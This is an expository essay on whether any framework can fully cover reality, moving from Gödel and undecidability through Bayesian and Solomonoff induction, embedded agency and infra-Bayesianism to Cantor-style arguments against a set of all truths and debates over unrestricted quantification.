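Hawking's first reason was that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical statements have no proof, some physical questions have no predictable answer. His example, based on the Goldbach conjecture, was whether you can always divide an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which can be arranged in a rectangle. (A prime number of blocks makes only a single row, which doesn't count.) If the conjecture were undecidable, he suggested, this question about blocks would have no predictable answer.

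But for any actual set of blocks, someone can try all the divisions. Only the claim about every even number could be undecidable, and no collection of blocks in the universe is large enough to test that claim. When the physicist Freeman Dyson made a similar argument in 2004, Solomon Feferman replied that a theory can leave questions about whole numbers open without leaving out any law of physics. According to Svozil, Gödel himself did not think that his theorems mattered for physics. Svozil had heard from the physicist John Wheeler that Einstein's dislike of quantum mechanics may have influenced Gödel.

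Some questions that physicists care about are undecidable. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Their proof concerns infinitely large materials whose particles follow fully specified laws. Likewise, the rule of the Game of Life is complete, but no general method can determine whether a pattern will eventually die out. So Hawking's first argument shows at most that a final theory would not let us calculate everything.

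His second reason was that we are not angels who look at the universe from outside, so a physical theory refers to itself, and we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* makes much the same argument. But a law about atoms doesn't refer to itself as Gödel's sentence does just because the physicists who wrote it are made of atoms. If the first incompleteness theorem applies to a physical theory, it applies because of the arithmetic in the theory, whether or not the theory's users live inside the universe.

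Hawking may still have been right that the search will never end, for a reason that doesn't involve Gödel. Suppose the rule of the Game of Life had one exception, for a pattern of a million cells that had never yet occurred. Observers in the grid who had found the ordinary rule would have every reason to believe it, but they would be wrong. Someone outside the grid would see the exception if they could read the program, but would be no better off than the observers inside if they could only watch the grid.

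## A learner meant to allow for every possible world

Observers in the Game of Life could try to guard against an unseen exception by considering every rule their world might follow and using what they observe to decide between them. *Bayesian learning* is the standard theory of how to do this, and its results depend on which possibilities the learner starts with.

### How a learner becomes sure of a falsehood

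A Bayesian learner starts with a fixed set of *hypotheses*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation. The learner also gives each hypothesis a *prior* probability, with the priors adding up to 1. After an observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the *likelihood*, which is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, and then rescales the results to add up to 1 again.

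Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 0.3 or of 0.6, and starts with equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the expected change in the log-odds per toss is

½ ln 2 + ½ ln(4/7) ≈ 0.067

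After 200 tosses, the expected log-odds for 0.6 over 0.3 are about 13.4. If exactly 100 of the tosses are heads, the odds are (2 × 4/7)¹⁰⁰, or about 630,000 to 1. The learner is then almost certain that heads has a probability of 0.6, which is false. About 7 per cent of runs of 200 tosses have fewer than 90 heads, and in those the learner favours 0.3. More tosses make this rarer only because they make the learner more certain of 0.6.

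The learner has calculated everything correctly. The probabilities it gives to the hypotheses in its set must always add up to 1, so evidence can only shift probability from one hypothesis to another. A high probability means that a hypothesis has predicted better than the others in the set, but it may still have predicted badly. The learner's confidence in a hypothesis is therefore no evidence that the set contains the truth.

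In this example the learner at least ends up with the closer of its two hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a case where the learner never settles on one. The learner treats every coin bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses it expects another head with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. But the results come in runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. The learner's estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the result that won't occur at all in the next run.

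The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone doesn't settle. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter asking the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". A hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it. The first learner broke Cromwell's rule by considering only 0.3 and 0.6, which amounts to giving a probability of 1 to the claim that one of them is right. Gelb's learner allows for every bias but still gives a probability of 1 to the claim that the tosses are independent. To follow the rule completely, a learner would need a set of hypotheses that covers every logical possibility.

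### Putnam's diagonal argument

In the 1940s and 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to develop a formal logic of induction, which would determine how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no such system could do everything we would want from it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a simple version of the argument, about predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a rule that takes the bits so far and gives a probability to each possible next bit. We might want a universal predictor to meet two conditions:

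- On every sequence that a computer program could generate, the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1.
- The predictor is itself a computer program.

Putnam's argument shows that no predictor can meet both.

1. Suppose that some predictor does.
2. Run it before there are any data. Choose as the first bit one to which it gives a probability of at most ½. If both bits have a probability of exactly ½, choose 1.
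3. Give the predictor that bit, run it again, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue forever.
4. The predictor is a program, so this whole procedure is a program too. By the first condition, the probability that the predictor gives to the correct next bit must approach 1.
5. But we chose every bit so that this probability was never more than ½. This is a contradiction, so no such predictor exists.

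Laplace's rule meets the second condition, so it must fail the first. The procedure starts with a 1 because the rule gives both bits a probability of ½. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is 0. This makes the probabilities equal again, so the next bit is 1. The sequence continues as 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is an easy pattern to predict.

As with Wolpert's inference devices, the difficulty is specific to each predictor. A second program could simulate the first and so predict the sequence that defeats it, but some other sequence would defeat the second program.

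### Solomonoff's prior

A predictor that doesn't have to be a program can easily meet the first condition. Every program is a finite text, so there are only as many computable hypotheses as whole numbers, and we can give each a positive prior. The *mixture* of these hypotheses averages their predictions, weighting each by the hypothesis's current probability. If one of the hypotheses is true, the mixture's predictions will converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability 1.

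The mixture also has a guarantee that holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of −log₂ p at each step, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If a hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,000, the mixture gives every sequence at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The mixture's total penalty can therefore exceed that of the hypothesis by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, however long the sequence is.

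In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed basing the priors on the length of programs. In his proposal, fair coin tosses supply the program for a universal computer, one that can run any program. Solomonoff's prior probability for a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. The chance of tossing a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of tossing a particular 20-bit program is about one in a million, so sequences with short programs get high probabilities. The prior covers every sequence a program could generate, including Gelb's doubling runs, and every random process whose probabilities a program could calculate.

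No program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything more, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. But a computer can run all programs in parallel and add to a running total whenever one of them produces a given sequence. The total never falls, and it approaches the true probability, although nobody can tell how close it is. Mathematicians call a quantity that can be approximated this way *semi-computable*.

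We can seemingly get around Putnam's argument by weakening his second condition to accept semi-computable probabilities. The mixture of all semi-computable hypotheses is itself semi-computable, so the class contains a universal member. The diagonal argument no longer applies directly, because we would need a definite answer at each step to choose the opposite.

Sterkenburg argues that the escape fails because a prediction is a ratio. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the prior probability of the sequence so far followed by a 1, divided by that of the sequence so far. The approximations of both numbers rise, so their ratio can go up or down. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that these predictions are not even semi-computable, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. If they were, a program could feed the predictor 1s until the rising approximation for another 1 passed ½, which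 must happen eventually because a program can generate an endless row of 1s. The program could then insert a 0, go back to 1s until the approximation passed ½ again, insert another 0, and so on. A program would therefore generate the whole sequence, yet the predictor would give a 1 a probability above ½ at every inserted 0, so it would never converge.

Anyone using Solomonoff's prior would have to stop the approximation at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, it is hard to see how a person could follow the method. Allowing imaginary machines that can solve Turing's problem doesn't help, because the same arguments apply at every higher level. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

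Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal computer, because that choice determines which programs are short. Sterkenburg points out that for any ordinary predictor, we can choose a universal computer that makes the predictor count as an approximation of the prior. Solomonoff's defenders often treat the prior as an ideal that real methods should approximate, but this advice rules out very little until someone gives a reason to prefer one computer, and that reason would be an assumption about the world.

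### Belot on Bayesian pride

Under the usual axioms of probability, Bayesians must be certain that they will learn the truth in the long run. For example, a Bayesian asking whether a sequence will contain only finitely many 1s must give probability 1 to eventually becoming as sure as one likes of the right answer. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that this requires a kind of arrogance, because for some questions failure to learn the truth is typical.

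Belot uses a topological sense of "typical", which we can describe as a game. Two players take turns adding as many bits as they like to an infinite sequence. A property is typical if the second player can make sure that the sequence has it, whatever the first player writes. A learner is open-minded about the hypothesis if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise the hypothesis's probability above ½ and another would lower it below ½. Against such a learner, the second player can use every turn to add bits that raise the probability and then bits that lower it. The learner then keeps changing its mind and never settles on the truth. Failure is therefore typical, even though the learner gives it a probability of 0.

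Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry mostly disappears if we think about large but finite numbers of observations. Nobody reaches the infinite limit, and at any finite stage a Bayesian can give a high probability to being close to the truth without being certain of it.

The topological sense of "typical" is also questionable. The second player could add longer and longer runs of the same bit, which would stop the proportion of 1s from settling at ½. It is therefore topologically atypical for a fair coin to land heads half the time in the long run, but people aren't arrogant to expect this. *Pride and Probability* finds several kinds of question for which convergence to the truth is topologically typical, although every sufficiently complex class of questions also includes some for which it isn't.

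Belot's argument therefore gives Bayesians little reason to expect failure. It is a stronger objection to citing the convergence theorems as a reason to trust a prior. The theorems establish convergence with probability 1, but that probability is calculated from the learner's own prior, so using them to justify that prior is circular.

### A learner smaller than its world

Bayesian guarantees often assume *realizability*, meaning that the learner gives the true description of its world a positive prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that a learner inside the world can't count on this. A Bayesian learner has to hold all its hypotheses in full from the start, but an embedded learner is smaller than the world and can't hold even one exact model of it. Without realizability, the limit on total penalties still applies, but the learner's probabilities may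 swing back and forth forever and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

An embedded learner also has to model itself. *Embedded World-Models*, by Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an exact model of the world would include the learner, so part of the model would have to be as big as the learner itself. Like Breuer's theorem, this argument applies to the learner's full state but not to its program text, which the learner can contain. A small learner might therefore know the laws and the starting state of its world. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but point out that such a learner could work out only a few of the consequences. It might know the correct laws of the atmosphere but be unable to calculate whether they predict rain tomorrow. Bayes' rule would then be of little use, because the learner wouldn't know the likelihoods.

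Gelb makes the stronger claim that a learner can't even specify a hypothesis that is harder to compute than the learner itself. In a comment on Gelb's essay, a reader offers a counterexample. Suppose a black box takes a network of people and reports either the size of the largest group who all know each other or the size of the largest group of complete strangers. For big networks, no known method can calculate either number quickly. But a learner can find out which one the box reports by giving it a network of 1,000 people who all know each other, since the answer will be either 1,000 or 1. Someone replying to the comment accepts the example but argues that such cases are contrived, and that no set of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn from would include an exact description of the universe.

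A learner can also have trouble allowing for worlds that contain other learners like itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. It isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't among the worlds the first one considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. Ordinary programs have a similar problem. If two of them play a game and try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other's simulation, and neither finishes.

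A player's prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives some probability to the other player's actual strategy. Demski and Garrabrant describe one way to ensure this, using a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a paradox. They call this a very general solution, but it requires unlimited computing power. Kosoy and Pathak still consider the problem open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), because nobody has found a general and natural class of strategies that contains the strategies needed to learn that class.

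### Hypotheses that leave things out on purpose

A hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a learner might suppose only that a coin's probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.7, and that it may vary from toss to toss. This is true of a fair coin, but it doesn't specify that the coin is fair. The learner doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. It chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that could predict objects with ordinary probabilities but would need a set of distributions for people.

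Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. A very good predictor called Omega will ask one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance, accepts. But whenever it can, Omega asks a question he will get wrong, so he wins only if he would answer both correctly, which has a 1 in 4 chance. His expected loss is ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $1.10, or about 48 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, declines because she allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Bob could also learn to decline after losing a few times, but only if his prior gave some probability to an Omega that predicts him.

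The theory measures success by *regret*, the difference between what the learner earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses between options while an opponent picks the probabilities from the set that the true hypothesis allows. Kosoy found a method with limited regret for certain kinds of hypotheses, and Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider range of decisions. Neither work showed that a computer could run the methods in a reasonable time.

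In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast method for a special case where the constraints and rewards are all linear. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are *NP-hard*, meaning a fast method for any of them would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

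Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first small working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chose between two options that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of a 1,000-point loss.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
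|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the consequences of a badly wrong prior, but its caution hurt its performance when most worlds were safe. However, both agents had risky worlds among their hypotheses, so the test provides little evidence about possibilities that nobody included.

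Infra-Bayesianism also keeps a weaker version of the old assumption. At least one of the learner's hypotheses must still be true, even if it is incomplete. A hypothesis that allowed everything would certainly be true but useless for choosing an action, because any action could have the worst possible result.

### None of the above

Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists should reserve some probability for a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the others on the list is true. The list must then include a true hypothesis, and Cromwell's rule is satisfied. But Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't give a probability to any particular observation.

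Suppose the learner with the fair coin assigns a prior of 0.45 to each of the two biases it considers and 0.1 to the catch-all, and then sees 100 heads in 200 tosses. If "none of the above" means a fair coin, the data are about 59 times as probable under it as under the 0.6 hypothesis, and its probability rises to about 93 per cent. If it means a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, its probability falls almost to zero. The learner has to specify the alternative to choose between these figures, and a specified alternative is no longer a catch-all.

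Shimony knew about this difficulty. Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists should only compare specific hypotheses, since the likelihood of the catch-all drops out of the comparison. This works, but the learner can then say only that 0.6 is doing far better than 0.3, which was already clear, and not how probable any hypothesis is.

In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommended a different remedy, which was to test a Bayesian model after fitting it by simulating new data from it and checking whether the real data look similar. If heads had a probability of 0.6, 200 tosses would produce about 120 heads, and 100 or fewer only about one time in 400. A result that low would alert the learner to a problem, even if it had no alternative model.

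A check can reveal only the kind of misfit that someone decides to look for. Suppose that the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails and that the learner considers every possible bias. The learner settles on a probability of ½, and the number of heads fits perfectly. Someone who thought to count the changes from one result to the other would find the pattern, because 200 alternating tosses contain 199 changes and a fair coin would produce about 100. If the results instead followed the binary digits of π, they would pass all the usual tests for randomness, and only a person who suspected π would find the rule. Gelman and Shalizi expect models to be false and use checks to find out where they fail, so they don't claim that a model is true because it has passed.

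### Alternatives that nobody had thought of

Scientists have often believed that their list of possibilities was nearly complete. Albert Michelson said at the opening of a physics laboratory in Chicago in 1894 that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. He quoted an eminent physicist who expected future discoveries in "the sixth place of decimals". Within eleven years, physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Planck and Einstein had started the quantum and relativity revolutions. Michelson had helped carry out the 1887 experiment whose unexpected result relativity later explained. He followed Cromwell's rule by adding that it is never safe to rule out further marvels, but this didn't help him predict any of them.

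One remark is weak evidence, but Kyle Stanford collected more in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so. In 1868, for example, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He doesn't seem to have seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material, an idea that August Weismann later developed. The evidence available to Darwin also fitted that idea. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least in fundamental theory.

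Ludwig Fahrbach and others reply that the past is a poor guide because science has grown so fast. Most of the scientific work ever done dates from the last few decades, which means far more people have looked for alternatives to current theories than ever looked for alternatives to Darwin's. Most of the best theories have also survived those decades. Stanford answers that more scientists don't necessarily produce more varied ideas, since peer review and competition for grants favour cautious projects. Surviving a few decades is also less impressive given that Newton's mechanics lasted two centuries.

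Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend only the parts of a theory that were responsible for its success. Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, for instance, outlived the ether in which he thought light travelled. If such parts usually survive, unconceived alternatives threaten less of what we believe. Stanford objects that people identify these parts only afterwards, by looking at what survived. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether one of the best-supported things in physics. The objection weakens the defence considerably, because scientists would need to know now which parts of current theories to trust.

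In 2015, Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argued that a failed search for alternatives can itself support a theory. If many capable people have looked for a rival theory and found none, there may be few to find. Probability theory supports this reasoning, provided that the failure is more likely when there are few alternatives than when there are many. How much a failed search supports a theory depends on how good scientists are at finding alternatives that exist. The best evidence on that comes from historical cases such as Stanford's.

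## A complete list of truths

However long scientists search for rival theories, they can't be sure that their list is complete. The same is true of a list of ordinary objects. Suppose someone empties a drawer and lists the ten things they found. Every entry could be correct even if they missed a coin at the back, so the entries don't establish that the list is complete. Anyone who wants to say that it is has to add that as a further claim.

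Claiming that a framework has full coverage means making a "that is all" claim about the whole world. People can check such a claim about a drawer by emptying it, because they know how big it is and what would fall out, but nobody can check the world that way. Adding a catch-all hypothesis only names whatever the list lacks. It also isn't obvious what the items on a complete list of the world would be. If they are truths, the philosopher Patrick Grim has argued that no set could contain them all.

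### Armstrong's totality facts

Bertrand Russell held that once someone has listed all the particular facts in the world, it is a further fact that those are all of them. David Armstrong's *General truths* (2004) quotes Russell's defence of this view and builds on it. Armstrong wanted every truth to have a *truthmaker*, something whose existence guarantees that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* uses gold spheres to illustrate the difficulty. If only three exist and each is less than a mile across, then all gold spheres are less than a mile across. But the facts about these three don't guarantee this, because the same three could exist alongside a fourth that is more than a mile across.

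Armstrong's solution was to add a *totality fact*, the fact that these are all the gold spheres. He also proposed a totality fact for the whole world. It concerns *first-order* facts, which are about particular things and their properties and relations. It relates all of these facts to the property of being a first-order fact, and so guarantees that there are no others. The totality fact isn't first-order itself, so its existence doesn't make the list incomplete.

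Many philosophers find totality facts suspicious because such a fact excludes things entirely separate from it. The existence of the Statue of Liberty, by contrast, doesn't settle whether the Eiffel Tower exists. Raimondi (2023) argues in *Something Negative about Totality Facts* that totality facts are no more acceptable than purely negative facts, such as the absence of clouds from the sky. John Bigelow and David Lewis avoid totality facts by not requiring truthmakers for truths about what doesn't exist. On their view, "there is no fourth gold sphere" is true because no such sphere exists, and it could be false only if the world contained something more.

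This view is simpler, but it doesn't make completeness easier to establish. "That is all" doesn't follow from the entries on the list, whether or not it describes an extra fact. Someone who knew every particular fact could still wonder whether there were more.

### More subsets than members

Grim's argument relies on Georg Cantor's 1891 theorem that every set has more subsets than members. For a finite set, this can be checked by counting. A subset of the ten objects in the drawer either includes or omits each object, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, subsets.

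Mathematicians can't compare infinite sets by counting, so they treat two sets as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since we can pair 0 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on. Cantor showed that no such pairing exists between the members of a set and all its subsets. Here is an attempt at such a pairing for a set with members a, b and c.

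| Member | Its subset | Is the member in its subset? |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | yes |
| b | {c} | no |
| c | the empty set | no |

The members with a "no" in the last column form the subset {b, c}. This subset can't be in the table, because it differs from a's subset, which contains a, from b's subset, which lacks b, and from c's subset, which lacks c.

The general proof is the same. Suppose that f assigns a subset f(x) to every member x of a set, and let D be the set of all members x that are not in f(x). If f assigned D to some member d, then f(d) would be D, so d would be in D exactly if it were not in D. This is a contradiction, so f does not assign D to any member. Each member x has its own subset {x}, so there are at least as many subsets as members. Since no such f assigns every subset, there are more subsets than members.

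One consequence is that there is no set of all sets. Every subset of such a set would itself be a set and therefore a member of it, so it would have at least as many members as subsets.

### Grim's argument

*Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (Grim, 1988) applies Cantor's theorem to truths. Suppose there were a set T of all truths, and pick any truth, such as 2 + 2 = 4. For every subset S of T, either "2 + 2 = 4 is a member of S" or "2 + 2 = 4 is not a member of S" is true. Each subset gives a different truth, because each truth is about a different subset. Since T contains all these truths, it has at least as many members as subsets. Cantor's theorem rules this out, so there is no set of all truths.

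We can even construct a truth that a given set T of truths leaves out. Let t(S) be the truth that a subset S of T supplies. Let D contain every t(S) that is in T but not in its own subset S. If t(D) were in T, it would be in D if and only if it were not in D, so t(D) is a truth outside T.

For example, suppose T contains only "2 + 2 = 4" and "snow is white". Neither has the form t(S), so D is empty, and the missing truth is "2 + 2 = 4 is not a member of the empty set". Adding this truth to T gives a larger set, which leaves out another truth.

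Grim concluded that no being could know everything, because what it knew would form a set of all truths, which he argued cannot exist. He also rejected the opening claim of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* that the world is the totality of facts, and suggested that the universe itself is "essentially open and incomplete".

Tarski's theorem is about the language of arithmetic. Grim makes a related argument that no language that can refer to its own predicates can express every property of the things it describes. Such a language describes at least as many objects as it has predicates, and there are more sets of those objects than objects, so some sets have no matching predicate. The argument works only if every set of objects counts as a property, including sets that no rule picks out.

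### Truths without a set

Some theories allow *proper classes*, collections that can't be members of anything, and perhaps the truths form one. Grim objects that a class of all truths should be able to belong to further collections, such as the pair consisting of it and the class of all falsehoods.

*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) is a long correspondence about the argument. Alvin Plantinga agrees that there is no set of all truths but doesn't think it matters. "Every proposition is either true or not true" is about all propositions, and he sees no reason why they must form a set for us to say it. Logicians usually explain "every" in terms of a set, the *domain*, but their explanation itself uses the word, in "every member of the domain", so it can't be what gives the word its meaning.

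Grim replied with a version that replaces sets with properties. Suppose some property belongs to all truths and nothing else. By Cantor's reasoning, there are more properties that apply to at least one truth than there are truths. Yet each of these properties supplies a truth, such as the truth that it is a property. Plantinga denied that the diagonal property in this argument exists. If we pair truths with properties, this would be the property of being a truth that lacks the property paired with it. He pointed out that a similar supposed property, not applying to itself, is already known to lead to contradiction. Grim replied that if the diagonal isn't a property, it is at least a condition, and he could run the same argument with conditions.

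Plantinga also argued that Grim's conclusion undermines itself. If no proposition is about all propositions, then that claim can't itself be a proposition, because it would be about all of them. Grim conceded that he had trouble stating a general conclusion. He offered instead to refute any particular candidate for a proposition about all truths, but Plantinga answered that even the premises of those refutations would refer to all propositions. Plantinga seems right that Grim can't reject all talk of "all truths". But this doesn't show that there is a set of all truths, an idea Plantinga had given up at the start.

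In the 1980s the logician George Boolos developed a way of using plural expressions to talk about many things without treating them as a single collection. Someone who eats the peas on a plate eats peas, not a set of peas. Likewise, "the truths" could refer to all the truths even if no collection contains them all.

But Cantor's reasoning has a plural version. Suppose that whenever there are some truths, there is a single truth about exactly those truths, for example that they are truths. Now consider all the truths of this kind that are not among the truths they are about. The single truth about exactly these would be one of them if and only if it were not, which is a contradiction. A defender of plurals therefore has to say that for some truths, there is no single truth about exactly those truths. Grim objects that there would then be things without any truths about them. In *Truth without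 truths*, Catterson (2023) instead denies that being a truth is a legitimate *sortal* property, the kind of property that allows us to count things.

### Can "everything" mean absolutely everything?

When someone says a student knew everything, they usually mean everything on the exam. In *Unrestricted Quantification*, Florio (2014) surveys a debate about whether "everything" is ever used without such a restriction. *Absolutists* think it is, and *relativists* deny it.

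Timothy Williamson defended absolutism in "Everything" (2003), partly by showing how hard it is to state the alternative. Suppose a relativist says, "For every domain, there is something that is not in it." In this sentence, "there is something" has its own domain. If the sentence applies to every domain, it applies to that one, so there is something in that domain that is not in it, which is a contradiction. If it doesn't apply to every domain, it leaves open that some domain contains everything.

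Some relativists avoid general statements and instead offer to find something outside any domain an opponent specifies. Kit Fine proposed that however we interpret "everything", we *could* interpret it more widely. Critics suspect that a relativist who can say this about all interpretations has become an absolutist.

Russell's paradox gives relativists a powerful argument. For any domain, let r be the set of all things in it that are not members of themselves. If r were in the domain, it would be a member of itself exactly if it were not, so r must lie outside the domain. Michael Dummett called a concept *indefinitely extensible* if we can use any definite totality of things that fall under it to characterise a larger one. The concept of a set seems to be indefinitely extensible, and so does the concept of a truth, if Grim is right.

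An absolutist can reply that r doesn't exist. On the usual account, sets form in stages, each set from things available at earlier stages, and no stage comes last, so nothing collects all the sets. Relativists answer that this is arbitrary. Glanzberg (2024) says that the collection of all sets looks like a perfectly good set, and that we have no good explanation of why it isn't one.

Williamson himself devised a version of the paradox about interpretations of a word, which an absolutist can't escape just by denying that certain sets exist. He responds by denying that interpretations are objects. We would then discuss them in a language with additional kinds of quantifier, discuss the interpretations of that language in a still richer one, and so on without end. As Florio explains, this prevents the absolutist from generalising about all the levels at once, for example by saying that every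 interpretation has a domain. So both sides have trouble stating something they seem to believe. Studd (2017) sees the dispute largely as a trade-off between being able to talk about everything and to collect whatever we talk about.

If absolutists are right, "this framework leaves out nothing real" has a definite meaning and is either true or false. But talking about everything is much easier than describing everything. "Everything is identical to itself" applies to every undiscovered particle, but we learn nothing else about those particles from it. If relativists are right, any claim of coverage is limited to some domain, and someone could specify a set outside it. This is less damaging than it sounds, because there would be no fixed totality for the framework to have missed part of. Relativists can still make an open-ended claim, such as that any set anyone comes to recognise will obey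 certain axioms.

*Two conceptions of absolute generality* distinguishes a domain that contains every potential counterexample to a generalisation from a domain that no other domain extends. A claim of coverage depends on the first conception, because a single real thing that the framework can't describe would refute it.

### Carnap's practical question

In "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950), Rudolf Carnap distinguished *internal* questions, which are asked within a framework, from *external* questions, which are about the framework as a whole. A framework is a language with rules for talking about a certain kind of thing, such as numbers. "Is there a prime number between 10 and 12?" is an internal question, and we can answer it by calculation. "Do numbers really exist?" is an external one. Carnap argued that people misunderstand external questions, which he thought have no factual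 answer. He thought the sensible question is a practical one, whether to adopt the language, and that the answer depends on how simple and useful it is.

A later example from Hilary Putnam applies to the drawer. If only separate items count as objects, the drawer holds ten. Some philosophers also count every combination of objects as an object, so for them it holds 1,023, one for each subset except the empty one. On Carnap's view, people who give these two counts have chosen different languages and don't disagree about any fact. "Is that all?" then has no answer until someone chooses a language, and a framework can't cover or fail to cover reality independently of any language. Florio notes that on this view "everything" is always relative to a framework, but that philosophers have given this argument against absolutism less weight than the paradoxes.

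Quine objected in 1951 that Carnap had no good way to separate choosing a language from accepting a theory. Scientists believe in electrons partly because theories with electrons are simple and useful. If that is a reason to think that electrons exist, the simplicity and usefulness of the language of numbers could be a reason to think that numbers exist. Whether numbers exist would then be a factual question, as it is for electrons, although a much more general one.

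Carnap granted that how well a language serves a given purpose is a factual question. This makes his view less plausible for coverage than for counting combinations. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium salts had darkened photographic plates in a closed drawer. Physicists had no concept of radioactivity then, and they needed one because of what uranium does, whatever language they preferred. Counting the hammer and the torch together as a further object, by contrast, doesn't help anyone predict anything.

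### The truths that a set leaves out

Cantor's theorem is necessary relative to the axioms of set theory, since it follows from them. Grim's conclusion that no set contains all truths also requires that there be a different truth for each set of truths. This is hard to deny for sets, so it is reasonable to accept his conclusion.

However, the fact that every set of truths leaves out some truth doesn't imply that a single truth is left out of every set. Every whole number is smaller than some other whole number, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Likewise, every truth belongs to at least one set, the set containing only that truth. So Grim's argument doesn't identify a truth that no set can contain.

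The truth his method shows to be missing from a particular set is always "2 + 2 = 4 is not a member of D", because D contains only truths of the form t(S), and "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't have that form. Anyone who can specify the set T can work this out without investigating the world.

Grim points out that his argument also applies to some narrower kinds of truth, such as truths about mathematical systems. It does so when a truth about which truths belong to a set is itself a truth of the same kind. Truths about the positions of atoms in a drawer don't meet this condition, because a statement about which truths belong to a set doesn't give any atom's position. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a framework that describes every particle or every mind. Physics in 1895 didn't yet include radioactivity, but Cantor's theorem couldn't have shown that anything was missing.

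## A reasoner asked to show that its own methods are reliable

A method is *reliable* if it usually gives true answers. People can ask whether their methods are reliable, even though they can't check the world for everything they have missed. But any test of a method uses some method, and eventually a reasoner has to use one that is itself in question.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

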